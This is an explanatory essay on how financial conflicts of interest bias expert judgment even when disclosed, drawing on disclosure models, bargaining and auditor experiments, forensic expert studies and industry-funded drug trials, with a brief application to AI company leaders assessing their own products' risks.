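# How financial conflicts of interest bias expert judgment even when disclosed, and what this implies for AI company leaders

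## What a conflict of interest is and how disclosure is meant to work

A person or firm has a conflict of interest when it has a duty to judge impartially but stands to gain or lose from the result. A doctor who recommends a clinical trial and collects a fee for each patient who enrols has one. So does an accounting firm that audits a company while selling it consulting services, or a credit-rating agency whose customers are the firms that issue the bonds it rates. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling the audience about the conflict without removing it. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have studied how much a financial stake shifts experts' judgment, and whether an audience that knows about the stake can correct for it.

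The term "conflict of interest" is fairly new. Davis and Johnston, in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, trace its first use by a court in roughly the present sense to 1949, and they know of no ordinary English dictionary with an entry for it before 1971. But American lawyers were already concerned about the problem in 1908, when they adopted a rule on "adverse influences and conflicting interests". Their remedy, like the modern one, was to tell the client and get the client's consent.

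### Conflict, bias and corruption

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will have too much influence on how a professional serves a primary one, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of a study. The conflict exists even if the secondary interest never affects the professional's judgment. In *Commentary On Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board*, the philosopher Michael Davis describes a conflict as a situation in which some interest makes a person less likely to judge correctly than they otherwise would be.

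Bias is a feature of the judgments themselves. Training slides from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, define it as systematic error, or deviation from the truth (*Assessing risk of bias in included studies*). A valuer who is often wrong, too high as often as too low, is inaccurate but not biased, because the errors are not systematic. A person with no stake in the outcome can still be biased through habit or training.

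Corruption, in the ordinary sense, means knowingly trading one's judgment for gain. The OECD (2003) states in its guidelines for public officials that a conflict of interest is not in itself corruption. Once a private interest has compromised an official's work, the OECD prefers to call it misconduct, abuse of office or, in some cases, corruption.

If the doctor who receives the enrolment fee refers only patients who stand to benefit, she has a conflict of interest but is neither biased nor corrupt. If she sincerely comes to believe the trial suits more patients than it does, she is also biased. If she knows the trial is wrong for a patient and refers him anyway for the money, she is corrupt. The OECD's wording fits the second case badly, because the doctor's financial stake has compromised her work but she has made no bargain and hasn't noticed the effect. This case is the important one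 for most research on expert judgment.

People with conflicts of interest often take the label as an insult, but the National Academies say it describes a situation without judging the person in it. Lawyers seem to understand this better than doctors. Davis and Johnston write that the legal profession treats having a conflict as a normal hazard of practice, but censures lawyers for mishandling one.

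The National Academies give two reasons to consider an expert's financial interests, even if the expert objects that people should look only at their record or the quality of the decision. First, outsiders can rarely establish why an expert decided as they did, because a clinical trial or a course of treatment involves many small choices, each with a plausible reason behind it. Second, most people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it was sound, and those who can may find out only after it has done harm.

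Stakes can also be non-financial, such as promotion, prestige, or loyalty to friends or family. Policymakers mostly focus on money because it is easier to verify and measure, not because it is necessarily more corrupting.

### The logic of disclosure

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) points out that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and some consist of nothing else. It grants that disclosure would probably work among perfectly rational and informed people. Once they learned of an adviser's financial stake, they would work out which way and how far it biased the advice, then subtract that amount, a step known as discounting. An adviser who wanted people to listen would foresee this and so have a reason to turn the money down.

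That last step has some support. *Nothing to declare*, a study of professional advice, reports that advisers who must disclose conflicts tend to avoid them. Loewenstein and colleagues add that when public disclosure of health and safety information helps, it is usually more because those who must disclose change their behaviour than because the public reads the information more cleverly.

Suppose a house is worth $100,000, and the agent advising the buyer earns a larger commission if the buyer values it highly. The agent says it is worth $120,000. A buyer who doesn't know about the commission believes the agent. But if the buyer knows about the commission, and knows that agents in this position add about $20,000, the buyer subtracts that amount and arrives at $100,000, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

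The agent may keep exaggerating even so, because once buyers routinely subtract 20, an agent who truthfully says 100 is taken to mean 80. The economist Navin Kartik formalised this in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008). In his model, a speaker wants the listener to believe in a high number but is deterred from misstating the truth, whether by the risk of penalties, the work of falsifying the accounts, or discomfort. Almost every speaker inflates anyway, and the listener expects this, adjusts, and is not systematically deceived. Claims stay close to the truth when the deterrents are strong. When there is almost nothing to deter lying, claims become extremely inflated, and speakers with quite different things to report make the same claims at the top of the scale, so the listener can no longer tell them apart.

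Kartik built on an older model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an adviser can lie without penalty. Crawford and Sobel asked what a well-informed adviser can credibly tell a listener when the two want somewhat different things. They proved that the adviser will, in effect, reveal only which range the truth lies in, and that the listener does better the closer the two parties' interests are.

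A simple example based on their model shows why. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the listener's estimate to be 10 too high. Exact figures would not be credible, because the adviser would add 10, the listener would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would then add 20, and so on. Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose instead that "low" means 0 to 30 and "high" means 30 to 100. The listener guesses the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the truth is 30, the adviser wants the listener to believe 40, which is 25 away from either guess, and so has no preference between the two words. Below 30 the adviser prefers "low" and above 30 prefers "high", so the adviser has no reason to lie. The adviser can credibly distinguish five ranges if the gap between their interests shrinks from 10 to 2, but can convey no information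 if it grows to 25.

The listener in this model knows exactly what the adviser wants, which amounts to perfect disclosure. The listener's estimates are right on average, but they are still less precise than they could have been with an adviser who had no stake. The example of the buyer who subtracts 20 and lands precisely on 100 therefore, if anything, overstates what disclosure can do.

Later theorists found cases in which disclosing a conflict of interest does harm even when everyone reasons perfectly. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared advice under mandatory disclosure with advice where the adviser's bias stays hidden. In many of their scenarios, both sides did better when the bias was hidden, partly because the more biased kind of adviser could then communicate more precisely. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert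 who sometimes has no information and therefore stays silent. A listener who knows that the expert is biased upward suspects that the silence hides bad news, and so acts on too low an estimate. When the expert's bias is small, disclosure leaves the listener worse off. These results come from models and depend on their assumptions, but they mean that the case against relying on disclosure does not rest entirely on human error.

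### Where the subtraction goes wrong

In the house example, disclosure might change the agent's behaviour too. After telling the buyer about the commission, the agent might say 135. The buyer, suspicious but unsure how much to discount that figure, might then subtract 10.

| Case | Agent says | Buyer subtracts | Buyer believes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 120 | 0 | 120 | +20 |
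| Disclosure works as intended | 120 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Disclosure backfires | 135 | 10 | 125 | +25 |
| Honest agent, routine discount | 100 | 20 | 80 | −20 |

The buyer's error is the agent's exaggeration minus the buyer's discount. As long as the discount doesn't exceed the exaggeration, disclosure helps only if it raises the discount more than it raises the exaggeration. In the third row, the exaggeration grew by 15 and the discount by only 10, so the buyer's error grew by 5 even though the buyer was warier. Loewenstein and colleagues report this pattern in experiments with paid advisers.

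Disclosure works only if the audience knows how large the bias is, the adviser does not behave worse after disclosing, the audience is free to refuse the advice, and better advice is available.

It is hard to estimate the size of the bias from a disclosure statement. The buyer learns that the adviser has a stake, and sometimes how large it is, but needs to know that the stake added 20 to the valuation. Even the amount of the stake can be vague. The National Academies note that a consultant could report payments of "over $20,000" when the true figure is $200,000. To estimate the bias from the amount, people need some idea of how advisers in that position behave, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that those who lack one may ignore the disclosure. People also tend to start from the figure they have heard and adjust too little, even when they know it is suspect.

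Disclosure can encourage advisers to exaggerate in two ways. They may inflate their advice to offset how much they expect listeners to discount it (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel freer to follow their own interest because they have done the proper thing by disclosing (moral licensing). Loewenstein and colleagues concede that strategic exaggeration is logically odd, because a selfish adviser who gains from inflating the advice should already have inflated it to the limit. Kartik's model can resolve this. If conscience is part of what deters advisers from lying, and disclosure eases their conscience, then they should inflate their claims further after disclosing.

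How freely a client can refuse conflicted advice depends heavily on the client's relationship with the professional. Davis and Johnston observe that the clients of lawyers, accountants and engineers are often companies with bargaining power, who can insist that the professional remove the conflict or use it to negotiate better terms. A patient has much less bargaining power with a doctor. Refusing a recommendation just after the doctor has mentioned a fee can sound like an accusation, so the patient may feel more pressure to accept advice he now trusts less. Psychologists call this effect the burden of disclosure.

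Finally, a person who rejects conflicted advice needs another source. The house buyer can hire an independent valuer instead of guessing how much to discount the conflicted advice. But in other fields, the people with a stake are also the ones who know most. McCartney, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicts of interest in healthcare*, call conflicts a "wicked problem" because the knowledge and skill of conflicted experts are often valuable.

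### How researchers measure the bias

An audience can learn the size of a bias only if somebody measures it. Medical researchers do this by comparing groups of studies, and they report their results in a few standard units.

A risk ratio is the chance of an event in one group divided by the chance in another. In a Cochrane (2022) training exercise, 2 of 10 treated patients have the event, compared with 5 of 10 untreated patients. The chances are 20% and 50%, so the risk ratio is 0.4. The same measure can be applied to studies. If 60 of 100 company-funded trials favour the product, compared with 40 of 100 other trials, the risk ratio for a favourable result is 1.5.

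An odds ratio instead compares odds, which are the number of people with the event divided by the number without it. In Cochrane's exercise, the odds are 2 to 8 (0.25) for the treated and 5 to 5 (1) for the untreated, so the odds ratio is 0.25. This is further from 1 than the risk ratio, so a reader who mistakes it for the risk ratio will overestimate the treatment's effect.

A ratio of odds ratios compares the treatment effect found in two groups of trials. Suppose commercially funded trials of a heart drug find an odds ratio for death of 0.60, and trials with other funding find 0.80. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.75. A lower odds ratio for death means a larger benefit, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the commercially funded trials report larger benefits. It does not explain why, and the companies may have tested different doses or healthier patients.

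Publication bias is the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. Suppose ten trials test a drug that does nothing, and by chance five come out slightly in its favour and five slightly against. If the manufacturer publishes all five favourable trials and one of the others, five of the six published trials favour the drug. All six may have been run honestly and competently, and each paper may accurately disclose who paid for the trial. The reader still can't correct for the bias, because nothing in the published papers reveals the four missing trials.

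People who run AI companies sell AI systems and also assess how dangerous those systems are. The National Academies consider a conflict more serious when the stake is large, the expert has wide discretion, the harm could spread far, and few outsiders can hold the expert to account. All four conditions may hold when an executive judges whether the company's own product could cause a catastrophe. The executive's stake is well known, so much depends on whether knowing about it helps anyone correct for it.

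## How a financial stake bends judgment without dishonest intent

A doctor who is paid for each patient she enrols in a trial may sincerely come to believe that the trial suits more patients than it does. This is self-serving bias, the tendency to judge as true or fair what benefits oneself while believing one is being objective. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that a doctor with a conflict of interest usually knows which treatment pays better, asks in good faith which is best for the patient, finds the answer unclear, and settles on the one that pays. They argue that people wrongly imagine a doctor who knows which treatment is best for the patient and chooses the one that pays her more.

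Conflicts of interest seem to affect auditors in the same way. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often don't know how much a conflict has compromised them.

### How the stake gets in

Suppose the doctor is considering a 70-year-old man with mild kidney trouble for the trial. She looks first for reasons it might help him and stops reading once she has found a few. If her fee depended on keeping him out, she would start with the side effects.

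She also holds evidence she likes to a lower standard. She takes a small encouraging study as a sign that the trial is promising, but dismisses an equally small discouraging one as too small to count. She can read some facts either way, treating the kidney trouble as a minor complaint or a reason for caution depending on what she hopes to conclude. When she checks her reasoning afterwards, she finds relevant studies and symptoms but no thought of the fee.

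Each of these steps depends on ambiguity. If the trial's rules exclude anyone with kidney disease, more reading won't change the answer, the standard of proof is fixed, and the laboratory result has only one meaning. She would also find it hard to overlook her own mistake, because the trial's monitor would point it out. Cain and Banker argue that doctors in general find it fairly easy to be objective when they are certain of the best course, and much harder when they aren't.

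Psychologists have some idea of why people don't notice their own bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) cites earlier research showing that arguments for one's own side come to mind more readily than arguments against it. Someone who has argued for a position therefore starts with more reasons for it than against it when she later tries to be neutral, and she has little insight into how that imbalance arose. She may also adjust her beliefs to fit what she has already said, to avoid seeing herself as a hypocrite.

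### Changed beliefs and changed reports

An observer cannot tell whether an adviser who favours the payer believes the advice or is only saying it. Researchers have separated these possibilities by varying when people learn about their stake and by paying them for accurate private judgments.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same materials. Before they bargained over a settlement, each privately predicted what a judge who had read those materials had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess.

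Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file. In those pairs, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% failed to settle. Other pairs read the file and made their predictions before learning their roles. In those pairs, the predictions of the future plaintiffs and defendants differed by only about $6,900, which was due to chance because nobody had a side yet, and 6% failed to settle.

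Students who slanted a private prediction could only lose the bonus, so the wider gap in the first group suggests that knowing their side changed what they believed. The bargaining results also support this. By then everyone had a role and the same reason to bargain hard, so if the students had only been exaggerating their case, the pairs who learned their roles late would have failed to settle just as often. The groups differed only in whether they knew their side while they read and predicted, so the first group's extra failures to settle probably came from how they took in the evidence.

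*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it matters when advisers learn about a commission. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned extra for recommending a particular one. Some learned which investment carried the commission before they looked at the options, and others only after they had evaluated them. Both groups had the same incentive to give bad advice when they made their recommendation, but those who knew about the commission from the start more often recommended the investment that paid it. An adviser who has already judged the other investment better must knowingly go against that judgment to earn the commission, and fewer people are willing to do that.

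Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman instead paid advisers for accuracy. They put 112 people in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a fictional company and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see, with instructions to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers whose private valuation came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

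The sellers' advisers put the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When the researchers asked how far their role had pushed their private figure up or down, the advisers admitted to some bias, but much less than their figures showed. An experiment with another 112 people, in which every adviser earned a flat fee, gave similar results.

| Private valuations, in $ millions | First adviser experiment | Second adviser experiment |
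|---|---|---|
| Sellers' advisers | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Buyers' advisers | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Gap between the two sides | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gap the advisers' own estimates of bias would explain | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The advisers could also bet on their valuations. In the second experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and 25% were.

This is good evidence that beliefs changed, but as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, the advisers had already taken a public position and may have repeated it in private just to be consistent. The bargaining experiment doesn't have this problem, because the students wrote down their predictions before saying anything to the other side. Both results are hard to explain unless people believed what they wrote.

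The adviser experiments give less clear evidence about the effect of money. In the first, some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more if the price moved their client's way, and some hoped their client would reward them with future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the advisers' private valuations. Even advisers on the flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, favoured their client. Moore and colleagues conclude that being answerable to someone with a known preference had more effect than pay. They suggest that people who slant their advice for money can tell themselves they did it for the money, and so have less need to believe the advice.

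That may be right, but the study split 56 advisers among six combinations of role and pay, and about nine in each is too few to detect anything but a large effect. In *Bribing the Self*, loyalty can't explain the bias, since the only person the advisers could be loyal to was the client they were misleading. A commission alone can evidently bias judgment. In most real jobs, though, people work with whoever pays them, so loyalty and pay bias judgment in the same direction.

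### Experts hired by one side

In another experiment, Moore and colleagues tested professionals instead of students and paid volunteers. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest firms five accounting problems that the rules didn't settle. In one, a company pays $200 million for a losing football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million, and then records $212 million as goodwill, an intangible asset. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

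The difference is modest, and the two groups did not differ significantly when the auditors said what they thought the right figures were. But a line in a questionnaire shifted experienced auditors' answers somewhat, even though no money changed hands and nobody had to defend those answers to a client.

A more realistic test comes from the courts. American lawyers hire psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how likely a sex offender is to reoffend, and studies of real cases had found that each side's experts tended to score the same offender in that side's favour. That might only mean that lawyers pick experts who already agree with them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this explanation with an experiment.

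Researchers offered experienced forensic experts a free two-day workshop in return for some paid consulting on what looked like a large batch of real cases. The experts came back weeks later, and each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer. They earned $400, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The researchers had randomly assigned them to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. All 108 experts scored the same offenders.

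Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means the average expert on the prosecution's side scored the offender higher than about four in five experts on the defence's side did. Other differences were smaller, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, not every expert showed bias.

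Comparing the two scoring tools the experts used supports the point about ambiguity. On one, a psychopathy checklist, a clinician scores traits such as lack of remorse from 0 to 2 each, for a maximum total of 40. The two sides' scores differed by about three points. They differed less on the other tool, the Static-99R, which relies on facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* attributes the smaller gap to the Static-99R's structure, which leaves less to judgment. An expert can sincerely see more or less remorse in a file, but has much less freedom in counting convictions.

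Because the experts were assigned at random, the lawyers could not have picked sympathetic ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the fee, feeling part of a team, and whatever the lawyer said in those 15 minutes. A real engagement combines all three, usually for longer and for more money.

Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) report in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that, in follow-up surveys, the experts accepted that experts in general favour the side that hires them, but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. According to Pacific Standard, participants still thought the problem lay with others after Murrie and Boccaccini sent them their scores to compare with everyone else's. Doctors likewise tend to say that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but not themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional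 Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators named willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, but introspection is a poor remedy for a bias that people can't detect in their own reasoning.

### Prior beliefs and uneven results

Outside experiments, people also choose whom to work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty which side they would work for in capital cases. Most (68%) would accept work from any of the prosecution, the defence and the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and on average this group opposed the death penalty most strongly. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence.

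An expert who agrees with an employer may have taken the job because of a belief formed years earlier, so the salary may not be the cause of the agreement. This makes it hard to estimate the effect of a stake by comparing insiders with outsiders, which is why the random assignment in these experiments matters. But even if the belief came first, the expert's opinion is no more representative of the profession, and the pressure of the job can still strengthen that belief.

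Studies don't always find that being hired by one side affects an expert's judgment. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each had a letter of engagement from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. They rated how likely the allegation was to be true, from 0 to 100. Average ratings in the three groups were between 19 and 32, and the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

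The hiring party did affect which evidence participants listed as most compelling. Those working for the defence listed more evidence against the child's account than those working for the victim's lawyer did. This fits the idea that a stake first affects which evidence people look for and only sometimes changes their verdict. But the difference was small (0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1) and barely significant. The letters also contained each party's arguments, so participants may have been responding to those rather than to who had hired them.

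Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same case materials and letters, only one of which produced the effect. They also cite a study of expert witnesses by McAuliff and Arter, in which the effect appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Being hired by one side seems to create a tendency to favor that side, but its strength depends on the setting, and nobody can yet predict it in a new setting with much confidence.

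Research on dishonesty has also had problems with fraud. In 2021 PNAS retracted a widely cited paper on honesty pledges because someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments, so it matters that other people have repeated the bargaining study. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 students at 12 American law schools to represent one side of a personal injury case, cite earlier work in which both lawyers and law students showed the bias on average.

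In these experiments, sums that were tiny compared with an executive's shares or a partner's income were enough to affect judgment. Larger stakes may do far more damage, but the experiments don't establish that, since the one that varied how advisers were paid found no significant difference.

### Why sincerity, warnings and payment offer little protection

In 2004 US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a friend with whom he had recently gone duck hunting. Scalia wrote that the country was in trouble if people could reasonably think a justice could be "bought so cheap". This answered a charge of corruption, but the concern was bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman argue that Scalia could have been influenced without noticing it.

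An expert's sincerity is a good answer to an accusation of lying, but it is almost no evidence of whether a stake has shifted the expert's judgment. When the seller's adviser privately values a company at $17.6 million and the buyer's adviser values the same company at $9.8 million, both are sincere.

This also undermines the models of disclosure in which the adviser knows the truth and decides how far to misstate it. An estate agent with a self-serving bias believes that the $100,000 house is worth $120,000. Neither fear of a penalty nor his conscience will restrain him, because he doesn't know he is saying anything false. If a buyer asks him to be frank, he will still say $120,000, and he has no more accurate figure to give.

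Paying advisers for accuracy has the same problem. To earn the bonus, they had to know the direction and size of their bias. They mostly got the direction right, but their estimates of its size accounted for only about an eighth of the gap in one experiment and a third in the other. Three dollars is a weak incentive, and a larger one might have made them think harder. But they were also poor at telling which of their valuations were accurate, even when they bet on it, and more money would not have given them that knowledge.

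Warning people about bias doesn't help much either. The auditors in the questionnaire experiment had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also just moved from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. They had good reason to be alert to bias, but the role they read about still affected their answers. In one of the earlier studies that Otzipka and Volbert review, telling mock experts to consider the evidence for and against a witness also did not help.

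Some economists object that professionals have much stronger reasons to be accurate than laboratory volunteers do, such as the threat of lawsuits and the loss of a reputation. Moore and colleagues concede that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud, and they call this perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results. But they argue that the pressures on an auditor favour the client. The auditor knows the client personally and will face the client's displeasure at once, while the investors who rely on the audit are strangers and any lawsuit is years away and unlikely. Moore and colleagues also criticise the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which raised US criminal penalties for accounting fraud, because a penalty can deter only people who realise they are doing something wrong.

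That answer is an argument, not an experimental result, and whether it holds depends on the job. When errors are discovered quickly and the expert suffers the consequences, the pressure to be accurate may well outweigh the financial stake. Otherwise, experts have to find their errors unaided, and some methods work better than others. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein describes attempts to remove the bias from negotiators. Having them write an essay from the other side's point of view didn't work, but having them list the weaknesses in their own case helped a bit.

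## Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Drug companies have far more at stake than participants did in the experiments on advisers and auditors, which used small sums and mostly invented cases. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, cites estimates that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds 70% of trials. Of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding and 47% involved industry analysts, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*.

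Universities and governments test many of the same drugs as manufacturers, so researchers can check whether the results depend on who paid. The sponsorship effect is the difference in reported results between studies paid for by a party with a stake in the outcome and comparable studies paid for by others. The main difficulty is finding comparable studies.

### The simple comparison

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of the company-sponsored ones would. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.17 to 1.37.

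Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed less often with their results (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on harms, too few to show a difference either way.

The reviewers found that company-sponsored studies did as well as others on standard quality checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and how many patients dropped out. Company-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment.

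An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reached similar conclusions about quality but gave a higher figure, an odds ratio of 4.05, for results that favour the sponsor. Part of the gap arises because an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the risk ratio for the same data. If half of the studies without company funding favour the drug, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that 80% of the company-funded studies do, a risk ratio of 1.6.

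Neither review can show that company money caused the difference. Suppose companies drop weak drugs early, so that 7 in 10 of the drugs they take into large trials work, while public funders test more speculative ideas and only 5 in 10 of theirs work. Even if everyone runs perfect trials and publishes all of them, company-funded trials will be 1.4 times as likely to favour the drug, a bigger gap than Cochrane found. Statisticians call this confounding, because the two groups of trials differ in something besides who paid that also affects the results. Oostrom found this in psychiatry, where companies fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do.

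### Trials that ask the same question

A meta-analysis pools trials that address the same question, such as whether a type of drug prevents strokes. Researchers can therefore reduce confounding by comparing company-funded trials with other trials within each meta-analysis, then averaging the differences across many meta-analyses. The result is a ratio of odds ratios, which is below 1 if company-funded trials report larger benefits.

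*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies of this kind, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06), a small difference in the expected direction that could easily be due to chance.

They had planned in advance to split the eight studies by what each had measured. Some covered only whether a company paid for the trial. The ratio for those was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), so company-funded trials reported slightly smaller benefits, if there was any difference. The other studies covered whether the funder could influence the trial, for instance by designing it or analysing the data. The ratio for those was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). If the odds ratio for death were 0.80 in trials at low risk of such influence, it would be about 0.70 in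 trials at high risk.

This suggests that control over the trial does more harm than the money itself. But the two figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways, and Nejstgaard and colleagues say their results need confirming.

Researchers on a larger project, COMFIT, gathered the raw data from 17 earlier studies, covering 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data. This ratio is for commercial funding as such, so it fits poorly with the earlier 1.06. The full analysis could move the 0.90 in either direction. The main results are expected in 2026, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO, the research centre that leads the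 project.

Even the full analysis will miss part of the sponsorship effect. If a company paid for every trial of a drug, there are no trials with other funding to compare them with, so the COMFIT team had to drop meta-analyses in which all the trials had the same type of funding. This problem is especially likely with new drugs. The method also takes the question of each meta-analysis as given, so it reveals little about whether companies choose questions that suit them.

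### The same drug under different funders

Oostrom, an economist, compared trials of the same drugs. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the following years paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, but in only 1 of the 3 trials with other funding. All 17 trials were randomised and double-blind, and compared the two drugs on the same standard outcomes.

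Seventeen trials are too few to be conclusive. With 13 wins for Effexor across the 17, it would win at most one of the three other trials about one time in eight by chance, even if funding made no difference. Oostrom therefore collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment groups in all. She counted a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial or had other ties to it, such as an author who worked for the company.

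Paroxetine illustrates Oostrom's method. In trials in which the drug's manufacturer was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is the difference between those gaps, 14 points. Comparing the gaps allows for the possibility that patients in one set of trials were more likely to recover whatever they took.

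She then did the equivalent for all pairs of drugs together. To combine different symptom scales, she measured results in standard deviations, here the typical spread of results between treatment groups. The average drug beat the placebo, or the weakest drug in its trial if there was no placebo, by 0.35 standard deviations. The manufacturer's involvement added 0.17, or 49% of that average. It also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%.

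The size of the effect depends on which trials she included and how she weighted them.

| Published trials compared | Average advantage of a drug | Added by sponsorship | Added, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.35 | 0.17 | 49% |
| All trials, weighted by number of patients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Antidepressants only | 0.36 | 0.22 | 60% |
| Antipsychotics only | 0.31 | 0.09 (not significant) | 30% |
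| Drug pairs with at least one trial free of industry funding | 0.41 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Drug pairs tested only by industry | 0.30 | 0.25 | 83% |

The headline 49% gives a trial of 40 patients as much weight as a trial of 400, so the 33% figure is probably a better guide to how far off the evidence as a whole is. The last row makes sense because rival companies have opposing interests. Wyeth gains if Effexor does better and Lilly gains if Prozac does, while a university has no reason to favour either drug.

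A study that sorts trials only into "commercial" and "non-commercial" can group a trial funded by the drug's maker with one funded by its rival, so their biases partly cancel. This may be one reason why Oostrom found a clearer effect than Nejstgaard and colleagues did. Psychiatry may also be unusually exposed to bias, because clinicians score symptoms by observation, which leaves more leeway than a laboratory test. The two results are in different units, so nobody can say exactly how far apart they are.

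Oostrom also has some evidence on whether larger stakes lead to more bias, which the adviser experiments left open. The sponsorship effect was larger for drugs that were later prescribed more often. Companies may have pushed harder for good results where they expected a large market, but the inflated results could equally have increased sales.

### How results come to favour the sponsor

A company can affect the published result when it chooses what to compare its drug with, designs the trial, or decides whether to publish, and when the authors write their conclusions.

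The choice of comparator can determine a trial's result. A new drug that is no better than the best existing treatment may still beat a placebo, or a rival drug given at too low a dose. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024) discusses a survey of three major journals in which industry-funded trials used placebos more often than other trials did. Oostrom found that companies also tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors. Her 49% figure excludes the effect of choosing a weaker comparator because she compares only trials of the same pair of drugs, so the total advantage of company-funded trials is probably larger.

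Nutrition research shows how the choice of comparison can affect a trial's result. López-Moreno and colleagues (2025) reviewed trials of how unprocessed red meat affects risk factors for heart disease. Of the 23 trials that compared it with other animal proteins, 16 found no real difference. Of the 10 that compared it with plant proteins, 7 found that red meat did worse. A meat producer can therefore get a reassuring result from an honest trial by paying for a comparison with chicken.

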